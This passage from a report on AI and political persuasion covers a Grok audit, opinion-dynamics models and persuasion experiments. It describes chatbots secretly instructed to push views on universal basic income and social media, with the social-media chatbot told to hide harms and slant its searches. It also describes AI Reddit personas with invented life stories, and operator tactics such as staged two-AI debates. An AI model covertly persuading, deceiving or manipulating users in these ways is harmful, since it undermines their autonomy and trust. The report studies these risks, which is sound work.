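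They then removed the feature's four guidelines one at a time. The third was to give "truthful and based insights, challenging mainstream narratives". ("Based" is slang for unafraid of offending liberal opinion.) This guideline widened the gap by about 20 points, and without it the researchers found no significant lean. The guideline does not mention abortion, so xAI may not have intended this effect.

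The audit covers one subject, and the posts date from 2016. A different AI model classified Grok's claims, which could have introduced errors. Still, removing one guideline at a time is a good way to find the cause because everything else stays the same.

This case is also much subtler than the one in May 2025. Each explanation was about the post in question, so a reader who saw one or two would have seen nothing unusual. The researchers found the lean by comparing hundreds of answers, and they could trace its cause because xAI had published the instructions.

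### How a small lean can grow

To see what such leans could do to a whole society, Tsirtsis and colleagues adapted the Friedkin–Johnsen model, a standard mathematical account of how people influence each other. Opinions run from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour). At every step, people mix the opinion they started with and the average of their neighbours' opinions, as the AI presents them:

new opinion = λ × starting opinion + (1 − λ) × average of neighbours' opinions after the AI's changes

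Here λ is stubbornness, the weight people give to their starting opinion. The AI pulls each opinion toward its own neutral point, ν, the one opinion it leaves unchanged:

opinion after the AI's changes = *m* × real opinion + (1 − *m*) × ν

The number *m* is the share of the original opinion that survives the AI's changes. Suppose that everyone starts at 0.5, stubbornness is 0.3, the AI keeps 90% of each opinion and its neutral point is 0.8. A neighbour's opinion of 0.5 then appears as (0.9 × 0.5) + (0.1 × 0.8) = 0.53. After one step, everyone's opinion is:

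(0.3 × 0.5) + (0.7 × 0.53) = 0.521

At the next step the AI edits opinions that have already moved, so they move further, to about 0.534. The process settles when a further step changes nothing. Writing *x* for that final opinion:

*x* = 0.15 + 0.7 × (0.9*x* + 0.08) = 0.206 + 0.63*x*, so *x* = 0.206 ÷ 0.37 ≈ 0.557

The AI shifted each post by only 0.03 at first, but people's opinions end up 0.057 higher, nearly twice as much. More generally, if everyone is equally stubborn and gives and receives the same total influence, the shift in the average opinion is:

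final shift = (1 − λ) ÷ [λ + (1 − λ)(1 − *m*)] × the AI's first shift

In simulations on a real Twitter network of about 80,000 users, where 60% used the AI for their posts, the final shift in opinion was up to 8.9 times the initial shift. The largest shifts occurred when opinion was almost evenly divided and the AI favoured the smaller side.

These results depend heavily on stubbornness. In the worked example, raising it from 0.3 to 0.6 reduces the final shift from 0.057 to 0.019, and raising it to 0.9 reduces the shift to 0.003. People may well be that stubborn about politics, since messages from peers moved participants' views only slightly in the 2026 experiment on belief updates.

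The model also assumes that people never notice the AI's influence or hear anything from outside the network. Other researchers have tested the basic Friedkin–Johnsen model against experiments with people, but the version with AI has not yet been tested this way.

### The same AI in a divided society

The table below extends the worked example to illustrate how fragmentation changes the effect of an AI's lean in the model. Stubbornness is still 0.3. "Separate" means that people on one platform have no contact with people on another. The AI's neutral point is 0.8 if it leans in favour and 0.2 if it leans against.

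| Invented case | Shift in the society's average | Shift among the AI's users | Gap between groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| One connected population, everyone uses the AI | +0.057 | +0.057 | 0 |
| One connected population, a quarter use the AI | +0.017 | +0.017 | 0 |
| Only a separate quarter uses the AI | +0.014 | +0.057 | 0.057 |
| Four separate platforms, all AIs lean in favour | +0.057 | +0.057 | 0 |
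| Four separate platforms, two AIs lean each way | 0 | +0.057 or −0.057 | 0.114 |
| One connected population, half use an AI leaning each way | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Confining the AI to a separate quarter of the population cuts the average shift to a quarter of its size, mostly because fewer people use the AI. Separation itself mainly concentrates the effect on those users. If the same number of people used the AI in a connected population, the average shift would be only slightly larger (0.017 instead of 0.014).

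Separating users across platforms gives no protection if every platform's AI has the same lean. The four platforms then behave exactly like one, even if four companies own them and users on different platforms never meet. This is a realistic concern because Tsirtsis and colleagues found similar leans in five model families.

AIs with opposite leans cancel each other out in a connected population, because everyone hears from users of both. In separate populations, the groups move apart while the overall average stays at 0.5, so a poll that reported only the average would show no change.

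The gap grows further if people have already sorted themselves by politics. If two separate groups start at 0.6 and 0.4, and each uses an AI that leans the same way it does, the gap between them widens from 0.20 to 0.28. If both used an AI with a neutral point of 0.5, the gap would narrow to 0.16. AI influence could therefore reduce or increase polarisation, depending on where each AI's neutral point lies.

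AI models can differ sharply when researchers force them to take sides. Convovo, a research studio led by the Cornell professor Tapan Parikh, asked two models whom to vote for in nearly 500 races in the 2026 US midterm elections and required them to name one candidate in each. According to Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026), Grok 4.7 chose the Republican in 92% of its answers and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol chose the Democrat in 97%. GPT picked the Democrat in 57 of 67 heavily Republican districts, and Grok picked the Republican in 47 of 72 heavily Democratic ones.

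These figures show how consistently each model leans, but not how strongly. A model with a slight preference for one party could name that party's candidate every time. OpenAI objected that Convovo had tested the version for software developers, which does not reflect what people see in ChatGPT. A Ukrainian report, Сизов's *Грок обирає республіканців, а OpenAI обирає демократів* (2026), notes that the consumer apps refused to choose a candidate. Parikh later got them to choose with simple prompts, and their choices largely matched the earlier ones. The report also cites a Pew survey in which only 8% of Americans said they use chatbots for election information.

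Similar training text may give models some of the same leans, while each company's instructions and choice of search sources make them differ on others. In Convovo's test, for example, Grok's search results included the website of the conservative group Turning Point Action in 23% of answers. Both influences appear on the topic of abortion, where the Gemma model edited posts in favour of it and Grok's explanations leaned against it because of one instruction. How well fragmentation protects a society therefore depends less on the number of AI companies than on whether their models make the same errors and whether their users talk to each other.

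### When AI learns from what it has influenced

AI models may also become more alike over time if they learn from posts that earlier models helped to write. *AI Contagion in Social Networks* (Bos and Bosi, 2026) studies this loop for a single AI. In the model, people pick up errors from the AI and from each other, and remove some by checking. The AI then retrains on a mixture of its earlier data and what people now believe.

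Whether errors die out depends on how fast people pass them on, how much information comes from the AI and how much checking people do. Suppose that people get 30% of their information from the AI and that checking removes 20% of errors at each step. If sharing multiplies the errors in circulation by 1.3, the condition for stability is:

0.8 × [(0.7 × 1.3) + 0.3] = 0.97, which is below 1, so errors gradually disappear

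If sharing multiplies them by 1.5 instead, the result is 1.08, and even a small error keeps growing without anyone intending it. Removing just over a third of the AI's errors before they reach people would bring the result back below 1. These numbers are illustrative. The equations are an approximation for small errors, so they can show when a problem would start but not how large it would become.

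Fragmentation has a limited role in this model. Errors concentrated in one group take longer to fade when people mostly talk to others like themselves, but the stability condition does not depend on how clustered the network is. A divided society with the same habits of sharing and checking would therefore be no safer from this loop than a connected one, as long as its groups had some contact and used the same AI.

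## Experiments on AI messages tailored to the person

The leans researchers found in Grok and the other models each pushed all of a model's users in the same direction. An AI can also give each person a different argument, which is one reason to expect a divided society to be more vulnerable to AI influence.

This matters only if a tailored message persuades better than the best single message for everyone. The invented table of five small channels is based on the assumption that tailoring raises the effect on an exposed person from 4 points to 5, a gain of 25%. Experiments suggest a much smaller gain, at least when the AI can hold a conversation.

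### Three ways to use personal information

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran the largest test, reported in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. Between December 2024 and May 2025, they tested 19 language models on 707 political positions with 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom. In each conversation, a model argued for a position the researchers assigned. Conversations averaged seven turns and nine minutes. Participants rated their agreement with the position from 0 to 100 before and after, and the researchers compared them with a control group that no AI had tried to persuade.

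Before the conversation, participants also explained their view in writing. The researchers tried three ways of using this and other personal information:

- Prompting: they added the person's first rating and written reasons to the model's instructions.
- Fine-tuning: they trained models further on about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations. About half of these came with personal information, including age, gender, education, party and ideology.
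- Reward modelling: a second model used the same kinds of information to predict which of 12 or 20 possible replies would persuade the person most, and the chatbot sent that one.

The supplement to the published version of Hackenburg and colleagues' paper gives the gain from each type of tailoring. The table compares these gains with those from changes unrelated to the individual. Where the researchers ran several tests, it shows the range.

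| Change | Gain in points |
|---|---|
| Personal information, model without persuasion training | −0.20 to +0.77 |
| Personal information, fine-tuned model | +0.02 |
| Personal information, reward model | +0.35 to +0.89 |
| Personal information, fine-tuning and reward model together | +0.94 |
| **Personal information, average of all tests** | **+0.43** |
| Ten times as much computing power to train the model | +1.59 |
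| Instruction to give facts and evidence | +2.29 |
| Reward model added to open models | +2.32 |
| Newer version of GPT-4o instead of an older one | +3.50 |

A conversation without personal information moved opinion by 8.5 points, and knowing about the person increased that effect by about 5%. The study was large enough to show that this gain is small but probably real, with a plausible range of 0.22 to 0.64 points.

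The comparison probably understates how much the chatbots adapted. Even without a profile, a chatbot could respond to what the person typed, so the profile may have added little to what the conversation revealed. Conversations with GPT-4o moved opinion 2.9 points more than a 200-word message by the same model. Answering people's objections may explain some of that difference, but the conversations also lasted longer and contained more information.

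Two of the persuasion strategies were meant to adapt to the listener. In "deep canvassing" the model first drew out the person's views, and in "moral reframing" it argued from the person's own values. Deep canvassing did 1.5 points worse than a plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible, and moral reframing did 0.8 points worse.

### Facts, true and false

Providing information worked best. Hackenburg and colleagues counted the checkable claims in more than 91,000 conversations and found that each extra claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Differences in the number of claims explained 44% of the variation in effects between the experimental conditions. The reward model also made the open models more persuasive and led them to make more claims.

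Across all conversations, 81% of claims were mostly accurate, according to an AI fact-checker whose ratings agreed closely with those of professionals. But when the newer version of GPT-4o was instructed to supply facts, only 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The same instruction lowered GPT-4.5's accuracy from 70% to 56% in one study and from 82% to 72% in another. The newer GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the older one, but its share of accurate claims was about 13 percentage points lower.

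The false claims do not seem to have made the AI more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to make things up, its claims became slightly less accurate but no more persuasive. A likelier explanation is that models run out of accurate claims when they have to produce many. In the most persuasive combination of model, instructions and training, the AI made 22 claims per conversation and moved opinion by 15.9 points, but nearly 30% of the claims were inaccurate.

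Extra training with a reward model also raised the effect of a small open model from about 6 points to 9, as much as the older GPT-4o achieved. An operator who cannot get a leading company's model to write messages for such a campaign could use a small model trained this way instead.

### Why other experiments disagree

Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, seemed to find a much larger benefit from personal information. They had 900 people debate either another person or GPT-4 for about ten minutes, on questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. They assigned sides at random. Some opponents received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation.

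When participants faced GPT-4 with these personal details, their odds of ending up in closer agreement with their opponent were 81% higher than when they faced a human without them. GPT-4 without the details raised the odds by 22%, which could be due to chance. Having the details did not detectably help human opponents.

The effect of tailoring is the difference between the two versions of GPT-4. The original article called this difference statistically significant, but Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) withdrew that claim in *Author Correction* because of a calculation error. The details raised the odds by an estimated 49%, with a plausible range from 3% lower to 128% higher. Only 150 people debated each version, too few to tell a useless technique from a very powerful one. GPT-4 was also told to write only one or two sentences at each stage, and a well-chosen appeal may matter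 more in a message that short than in a long conversation full of facts.

An older approach chooses among finished messages instead of writing new ones. Tappin, Wittenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying the potential persuasive returns to political microtargeting*, first tested a set of messages on the public to learn which worked best on whom. According to a summary by the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, they then divided over 5,000 new participants into four groups. The first saw messages chosen to suit each person's age, gender and party, the second saw messages picked at random, the third saw the messages that had done best with the public as a whole, and a control group saw only plain facts.

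Messages chosen to suit the person were more persuasive than both alternatives, although the benefit differed greatly between the study's two policies. Co-author David Rand told MIT News that targeting on one attribute gave "just as much persuasive advantage" as targeting on several. A politically sorted platform reveals one attribute, its users' likely party, so an operator there may already have most of the information useful for targeting.

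The two designs test different kinds of tailoring. A finished advertisement can't adapt when it annoys a viewer, so choosing the right one matters, whereas a chatbot can drop an argument that is failing. Tappin and colleagues also knew how similar people had reacted to each message, while a model with a profile in its instructions has to predict reactions without that data. Hackenburg's reward model comes closest to their method, because it was trained on real reactions and chose between replies, and it produced some of the larger gains in the table. But those replies all came from the same model under the same instructions, so they probably differed less than finished advertisements do.

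Experiments with single AI-written messages have also had mixed results. In *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, an earlier study by Hackenburg and Helen Margetts, GPT-4's tailored messages moved opinion by 4.8 points and its best general message moved it by 6.2, a difference that could be due to chance. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* also found no clear benefit from tailoring. But in *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024) reported that messages ChatGPT had matched to people's psychological profiles influenced them more than general ones did, across four studies with 1,788 participants in total.

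*The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* likewise found a benefit from matching political advertisements to personality. The effects were small. For every 100,000 people, a perfect match instead of a typical mismatch would persuade about 2,500 more. That estimate relies on people's ratings of how persuasive an advertisement was, which are weaker evidence than a change in their views. Telling people about the targeting may not protect them. In *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*, Carrella, Simchon and colleagues (2025) found that matched advertisements kept some of their advantage despite pop-up warnings.

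These results suggest that personal information helps somewhat when a campaign can send only one short message, but much less when an AI can talk to the person at length.

### How persuasive an untailored AI has become

Tailoring may add so little partly because the general argument is already so strong. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* compared AI with five kinds of human persuader in conversations about British policy. The AI models had no profile of the person, only the instruction to provide information, which had worked best in the 2025 study.

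| Persuader | Shift in opinion, compared with a neutral chat |
|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 points |
| AI | 13.9 points |

The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the topics and did about eight hours of paid research. The top human performers in most groups won prizes of up to £1,000. Coaching let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have said in their place. None of the 275 people in the first two studies did better than the AI's average.

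The AI's advantage came from how much it wrote. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived within a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37 and did no better than the coached debaters.

The AI's lead over human persuaders was also statistically clear in 45 of the 49 demographic, political and psychological subgroups the researchers examined. An operator who wants to reach several communities may therefore not need a different argument for each. This weakens the case that divided audiences are easier to persuade, but it also means their differences give them little protection against AI persuasion.

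Instructions to provide information do not make every model more persuasive. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* tested the same instruction and found no overall benefit. It helped Claude, Gemini and Grok slightly in the first of two experiments, but cut GPT-4.1's effect from 17 percentage points to 13. Factual argument still seems to matter. In *Just the Facts* (2026), researchers had an AI try to talk people out of conspiracy beliefs, and its effect dropped sharply only when they told it not to use evidence or reasoned counterargument.

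AI's advantage extends to behaviour. In the last of the four studies in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, people could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after a conversation. They gave about 15 pence more after talking to an AI than after talking to canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years.

These effects fade. In a follow-up five to ten months later, the AI's effect on political opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. They may also be hard to achieve outside a paid survey. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) found that a chatbot that worked its arguments into everyday use had about a tenth of the effect of one openly persuasive conversation.

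### The Reddit experiment

A team at the University of Zurich tested tailored AI messages on people who did not know they were in an experiment. The team used the hidden AI personas mentioned earlier in the discussion of fake first movers. These accounts posted on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum with almost 4 million members, where people state an opinion and invite others to argue against it. The original poster awards a "delta" to any comment that changes their view.

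The team's draft, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), covers November 2024 to March 2025. The researchers randomly assigned each post to one of three kinds of AI reply:

- Generic: the AI saw only the post.
- Personalised: the AI also received guesses about the author's background and politics, which another AI had made from their last 100 posts and comments.
- Community-aligned: the researchers trained a model on comments that had earned deltas, so that it would match the forum's style and unwritten rules.

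For every post, the system wrote 16 replies and an AI judge picked the best. A researcher checked it, and an account posted it at least ten minutes later. The personalised replies earned deltas 18.0% of the time, the generic ones 16.8% and the community-aligned ones 9.0%, compared with 2.7% for human comments.

The human figure includes every casual top-level comment, while the AI posted only the best of 16 attempts, so the comparison favours the AI. A fairer comparison is with individual members who commented often. The personalised replies did better than 99% of them and the generic replies better than 98%. However, the accounts invented personal histories. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) lists a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter among the personas. Members may have awarded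 some of the deltas for a false life story rather than a good argument.

The result was 18.0% with personalisation and 16.8% without, which is weak evidence that tailoring helps. The researchers commented on 1,061 posts but excluded more than half because the posts were later deleted, leaving 478. If the three groups were about equal in size, the true difference could be anywhere from 7 percentage points against personalisation to nearly 10 in its favour.

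More surprisingly, the community-aligned replies, which imitated the forum, did only about half as well as the generic ones, even though Schroeder and colleagues expect AI swarms to gain influence by matching a community's slang and beliefs. The cause is uncertain because the community-aligned replies came from a single specially trained model, while the others came from a mixture of three. Still, the result doesn't support the idea that sounding like a group is enough to persuade it.

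The team told the forum's moderators about the experiment only after collecting the data, according to The Decoder. The moderators made the experiment public in late April 2025. They objected that nobody had consented, that the forum bans undisclosed AI comments, and that profiling users to target them was invasive. The researchers apologised for breaking the rules but argued that the subject was too important to leave unstudied and disclosure would have made the study impossible.

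The university's ethics committee had warned that the project would be "exceptionally challenging" and advised the team to inform participants as much as possible, iAfrica reports. Afterwards, the university gave the lead researcher a formal warning but at first defended publication, saying the risks were minimal and the insights important. Reddit then threatened legal action. The university said the results would not be published and that it was investigating, according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*. The short draft is therefore the team's only account of its findings, and it omits much of what others would need to check the figures.

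The experiment is better evidence about detection. The personas persuaded people openly on a forum whose users enjoy arguing, yet according to the draft, no user publicly suspected over the four months that AI had written the comments.

### A better message or an unanswered one

Targeting can help an operator by making a message more persuasive or by delivering it to people whom no opponent is addressing. The experiments so far provide evidence of a small gain in persuasiveness. They provide almost no evidence about the benefit of reaching people without opposition, because each gave people a single persuader or a single message.

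If tailoring adds the measured 5% instead of the assumed 25%, an operator who enters all five small channels in the invented table moves the society by 1.13 points instead of 1.35. That is still more than the 0.90 points for an AI in the dominant channel, but tailoring accounts for little of the difference, since the figure would be 1.08 without it. Nearly all of the remaining difference comes from the assumption that corrections undo a quarter of the effect in the dominant channel and only a tenth in the small ones.

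A rough calculation shows how much that assumption could matter. Suppose the effects of opposing arguments subtract. A person who hears an AI on one side and a professional canvasser on the other would move 13.9 − 6.9 = 7 points toward the AI's position. Someone who hears equally persuasive AIs on both sides would not move, and someone who hears only one AI would move the full 13.9 points. Keeping a human opponent away would then add about 7 points to the AI's effect and keeping a rival AI away would add about 14, compared with less than half a point from using personal information.

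It is uncertain whether opposing arguments offset each other so neatly. The debates run by Salvi and colleagues are a partial test, because participants argued an assigned side while hearing the other. In every group except the one where GPT-4 had participants' personal details, people tended to move toward their assigned side. This suggests that having counterarguments in mind can more than cancel a persuader's effect. But people who have just defended a position in public may stick to it for other reasons, and making an argument yourself is different from reading someone else's.

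Expecting opposition seems to protect people from AI persuasion much less than hearing it does. In *Just the Facts*, neither presenting the conversation as a debate nor telling people that the AI would try to persuade them detectably reduced its effect. When the conversation was presented as a debate, the AI still lowered belief in a conspiracy theory by about 12 points out of 100.

*When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (2025) put two AIs in the same conversation. One urged the participant to do something, and the other, called Yuu, argued against the first AI's latest point. The 480 participants came from a Japanese crowdsourcing site. The experiment was about conformity and, as the title indicates, people tend to go along when the objecting AI gives way. An operator could exploit this by running both sides of an argument and having one concede. To an outsider, a group that saw only such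 staged debates would appear to be hearing both sides.

If opposing arguments largely cancel out, divided audiences are vulnerable mainly where people hear only one side. That is less common than the division of platforms suggests, since most people use several sources. It is most likely in private chatbot conversations, where opponents cannot see the arguments they would need to answer. Most of an AI's effect on opinion had faded within ten months, so a much later reply has little left to undo, but an election may have taken place in the meantime.

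Targeting may also save effort. In *A method for evaluating cognitively informed micro-targeted campaign strategies*, Madsen and Pilditch (2018) simulated campaigns and found that targeted ones could gain by concentrating on voters who already viewed the candidate favorably. This benefit comes from choosing whom to contact, so it would remain even if everyone received the same message.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* points out that even if both sides in a dispute have access to the best AI, its developers can tilt the outcome by deciding which positions their models will argue for. If none of the leading models would argue for one side, its supporters would have to answer with human persuaders, who moved opinion only between a third and 70% as far as AI did, or with an open model they had trained themselves.

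## Eight weeks of hidden persuasion by a chatbot

In most conversation experiments on AI persuasion, researchers paid people to discuss politics with an AI for several minutes, so they measured its effect on people who were already listening. People who use a chatbot for recipes or travel plans may never discuss politics with it. For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, released in November 2026, Yamil Velez, Julian Nikolovski and Joshua Kalla built their own chatbot and secretly instructed it to argue with some users whenever a certain subject came up. They were imitating a company that quietly changes its chatbot's instructions, as happened with Grok in May 2025, but does so carefully enough to avoid suspicion.

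### The chatbot and its instruction

In the summer of 2026, the researchers emailed 4.97 million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. Of these, 4,423 signed up, and 3,160 were active enough to enter the main experiment. About three-quarters were Californians, half were registered Democrats and only 16% were Republicans. They were also more likely to have voted in 2024 (83%) than registered voters in the three states overall (72%).

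The chatbot worked much like ChatGPT, with web search, voice and file uploads. It ran on DeepSeek V3.2 unless the user chose Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, which 28% did at least once. Participants could bring over their preferences from the AI they already used. For four weeks they did paid tasks such as planning trips and checking political claims, and their average trust in the chatbot rose from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point scale. The researchers then divided them at random into three groups:

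- Hidden persuasion (1,422 people): for eight weeks, the chatbot argued against each person's existing view on universal basic income (UBI), a regular government payment to everyone, whether or not they work.
- Control (1,106 people): the chatbot had no such instruction.
- One open conversation (632 people): participants used the ordinary chatbot for eight weeks and then, in the final survey, had a single conversation with a chatbot that plainly tried to change their view on UBI.

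The researchers paid members of all three groups $4 for each week in which they held at least ten conversations.

Under the hidden instruction, when a conversation touched on jobs, money, taxes, automation, poverty or welfare, the chatbot was to mention UBI in passing and add one or two sentences for or against it, at most once per conversation. If there was no natural opening, it was not to bring up UBI. A second AI model checked these remarks, and the platform removed closing paragraphs in which they seemed forced.

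Velez and colleagues chose UBI to give persuasion a good chance of working. Politicians seldom discuss it, so few Americans are likely to have firm views on it. It is also relevant to many everyday conversations about work and money, and it is a policy an AI company might want to promote. A non-profit chaired by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has studied it as a response to unemployment caused by AI.

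### A tenth of the effect

The final survey asked three questions about UBI, and 81% of each group answered. In the table, positive numbers mean movement toward the side the chatbot argued for. In the last column, support for a payment of $1,500 a month counts as a vote in favour.

| Treatment | When measured | Effect (95% confidence interval) | Effect on a yes-or-no vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight weeks of hidden persuasion | End of the eight weeks | 0.034 SD (0.000 to 0.069) | 1 point (−1.6 to 3.7) |
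| One open conversation | Immediately afterwards | 0.36 SD (0.305 to 0.412) | 21 points (16.9 to 24.9) |

The effect of the hidden persuasion is at the edge of what the study could detect. It is statistically significant on a preregistered one-sided test, which tests only for movement in the intended direction, but the confidence interval reaches zero. Seven weekly surveys, which included one of the three questions, gave estimates between −0.020 and 0.023 SD. None differed detectably from zero, and there was no clear sign of an effect building up over the weeks.

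The result for votes is less reassuring than the result for opinions, because the study cannot rule out a shift of up to 3.7 percentage points. If the true shift is near 1 point, hidden persuasion moved votes about as much as ordinary campaigning does. *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary in *Nature*, puts the realistic effect of political advertising at under one percentage point, which can still matter in a close race.

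Timing probably exaggerates the tenfold gap. Velez and colleagues measured the open conversation's effect as soon as it ended, while many people in the hidden-persuasion group had last read an argument about UBI days or weeks earlier. In the first experiment by Chen and colleagues, a chatbot's effect shrank considerably within five weeks. Velez and colleagues found a similar pattern. The hidden effect was 0.099 SD among people whose own messages had given the chatbot an opening to raise UBI in the 24 hours before the final survey, and 0.059 SD among those who had given it one in the last seven days. These people may differ from the rest in other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive. The researchers dropped a second survey planned for four weeks later because the first effect was so small, and it is therefore unknown how much of the 0.36 SD would have lasted.

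### Few openings and short arguments

The researchers had expected almost everyone in the hidden-persuasion group to encounter UBI at least once. After five weeks, only a third had. For all three groups, they then added an economics story to the chatbot's daily news digest and suggested conversations about the economy on its home page. By the end, 60% of the hidden-persuasion group had encountered UBI. The researchers estimate that reaching that share without these additions would have taken another 11 weeks.

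The chatbot would have had even fewer chances to persuade people on other political subjects. Economic problems came up in 1.8% of conversations and everyday questions about money and work in 4.5%, but the war in Iran came up in only 0.7%, immigration in 0.3% and abortion in 0.04%, or about one conversation in 2,500.

If the 40% who never encountered UBI were unaffected, the effect on the others was:

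0.034 ÷ 0.60 ≈ 0.057 SD

The researchers' own estimate is slightly higher, at 0.068 SD (0.000 to 0.136). They counted people as exposed only if the chatbot had clearly argued its assigned side, because it sometimes hedged, especially when told to oppose UBI. By that measure, the instruction raised exposure by 51 percentage points.

Both figures are far below 0.36 SD, so rare exposure explains only part of the gap. Rare exposure alone would have roughly halved the average effect, to about 0.51 × 0.36 = 0.18 SD. The actual effect was less than a fifth of that, because the message was weak and its effect may also have faded.

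The hidden persuasion was weak partly because it was short. In a typical conversation where the chatbot raised UBI, the sentences that named it totaled 54 words, compared with 212 in the open conversation. In earlier survey experiments, AI persuaded people mainly by supplying a lot of information, and one or two sentences cannot hold much. The chatbot also raised UBI while the user was busy with something else.

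Repeated persuasion did not make up for this. The researchers predicted who would give the chatbot the most openings for persuasion by rerunning each person's earlier conversations through it with the hidden instruction. The third of participants with the most predicted openings went on to have 1.87 persuasive conversations on average, compared with 0.78 for the third with the fewest, but the first group's opinions moved no further than the second's.

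The models were persuasive in a separate test with 1,000 people before the launch, in which a single open conversation about UBI moved opinion by 0.56 SD with DeepSeek and 0.82 SD with Claude. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* also found Claude models the most persuasive of those from four leading companies. However, most participants in the eight-week field experiment never used Claude.

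This bears on a disagreement about how persuasive AI is. In *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, an article for the research organisation Forethought, Linch (2026) ranks current AI between an average person and an average professional persuader, giving more weight to AI's apparently small impact in the world than to its success in experiments. But Velez and colleagues used the same models in both settings and got very different results, which suggests that the small impact comes largely from the circumstances of ordinary use. The disagreement is partly about definitions, since Linch counts the ability to capture attention as part of persuasion.

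### When the user is already on the subject

A side experiment shows what the same platform could do when people discussed the topic the chatbot had instructions about. In late July, before the main experiment, Velez and colleagues randomly instructed the chatbot, for each of the 4,423 people who had signed up, either to argue that social media is good for mental health or to give a balanced account whenever social media came up. They also paid participants to discuss social media with it.

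Among the 2,922 people who answered that week's survey, the one-sided instruction moved opinion by 0.168 SD (0.095 to 0.240) compared with the balanced one. Three weeks later the difference was 0.101 SD, and it then stayed between 0.06 and 0.08 SD for several more weeks. About nine weeks after the researchers removed the instructions, it had fallen to 0.03 SD and was no longer distinguishable from zero.

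The chatbot most influenced what people believed about the evidence. They became less likely to agree that heavy social media use harms young people's mental health (by 0.18 SD) and that scientists consider social media harmful (by 0.19 SD). Support for banning under-16s from social media did not change detectably.

The side experiment was not preregistered. Besides steering people to the topic of social media, it used a more forceful instruction than the UBI test. The chatbot was told not to volunteer any harms and to word its web searches to find favourable research. This matters for fragmentation because a chatbot that selects the sources can give a one-sided picture even when every link leads to a different independent publisher.

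Hidden promotion can also work well when people ask a chatbot for help with a choice. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Ribeiro (2026) had about 2,000 people pick an e-book using either a search engine or a chatbot. A fifth of the books were secretly "sponsored". People chose these books nearly three times as often when the chatbot tried to persuade them as when they used the search engine. Participants had to pick a book and wanted suggestions, so the chatbot did not have to wait for a chance to promote one.

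Few people let a chatbot make their political choices in this way. Velez and colleagues cite figures from Anthropic for the last week of September 2026, about five weeks before the US midterm elections. Elections or voting came up in 0.51% of American conversations with Claude, and requests for advice on how to vote made up about 0.01%. The broader category of politics, public policy and social issues accounted for 5.75%. A company that gave its chatbot a broad political lean would therefore have many more chances to persuade users than one promoting a single policy, but it would also leave more evidence for outside auditors to find.

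### What would differ outside the study

Some features of the experiment probably made persuasion easier. Opinions on UBI should be easy to move, and the researchers paid people to keep talking and nudged them toward economic topics. Velez and colleagues expect even smaller effects on a more polarised issue or in a prominent election. UBI was not a major issue in the midterm campaign, and only about 0.7% of conversations on the platform concerned the midterms.

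Other features of the study made it harder for the chatbot to persuade people. Participants had used it for only four weeks, and the consent form had warned them that they might see persuasive material. Some may also have held short, careless conversations to reach ten a week. The researchers changed only the chatbot's instructions, but a company could also train its model to persuade. Such training made models more persuasive in the 2025 experiments reported in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*.

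The chatbot also argued against whatever each person already believed, so it pushed supporters and opponents of UBI toward each other. A company promoting a cause would instead push everyone in the same direction. The chatbot moved opponents 0.057 SD toward supporting UBI and supporters 0.022 SD toward opposing it, perhaps because arguments in favour were easier to work into a conversation. The experiment cannot show how much a chatbot would strengthen views that people already hold.

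A company could get a larger effect with less subtle persuasion, but users would be more likely to notice. Even the restrained version made people 0.13 SD more inclined to say that the chatbot was trying to persuade them, 0.12 SD more inclined to call it biased, and 0.11 SD less willing to keep using it or recommend it to a friend. After the open conversation, perceived persuasion rose by 1.55 SD and perceived bias by 1.28 SD.

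Political campaigns can be open about their aims, but they still have to get people to reply. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) describes midterm campaigns that used chatbots to text voters, including one by a West Virginia Democrat who is wary of AI. Such a chatbot can hold thousands of conversations a day. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) describes one campaign that reported replies from 1.7% of the voters it targeted. Between 10% and 20% of those who replied stayed in the conversation for an hour or more, which is at most about one in 300 of the voters targeted.

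Tadepalli also argues from the election results. Republicans accounted for about 90% of spending on AI-generated advertisements, yet polls in key races underestimated Democrats by about four points. This is much weaker evidence than the response rate, because an advertisement made with AI is still only an advertisement, and polls can miss for many reasons. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, likewise considers persuading people easy compared with getting their attention.

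### Scarce attention or rival sources?

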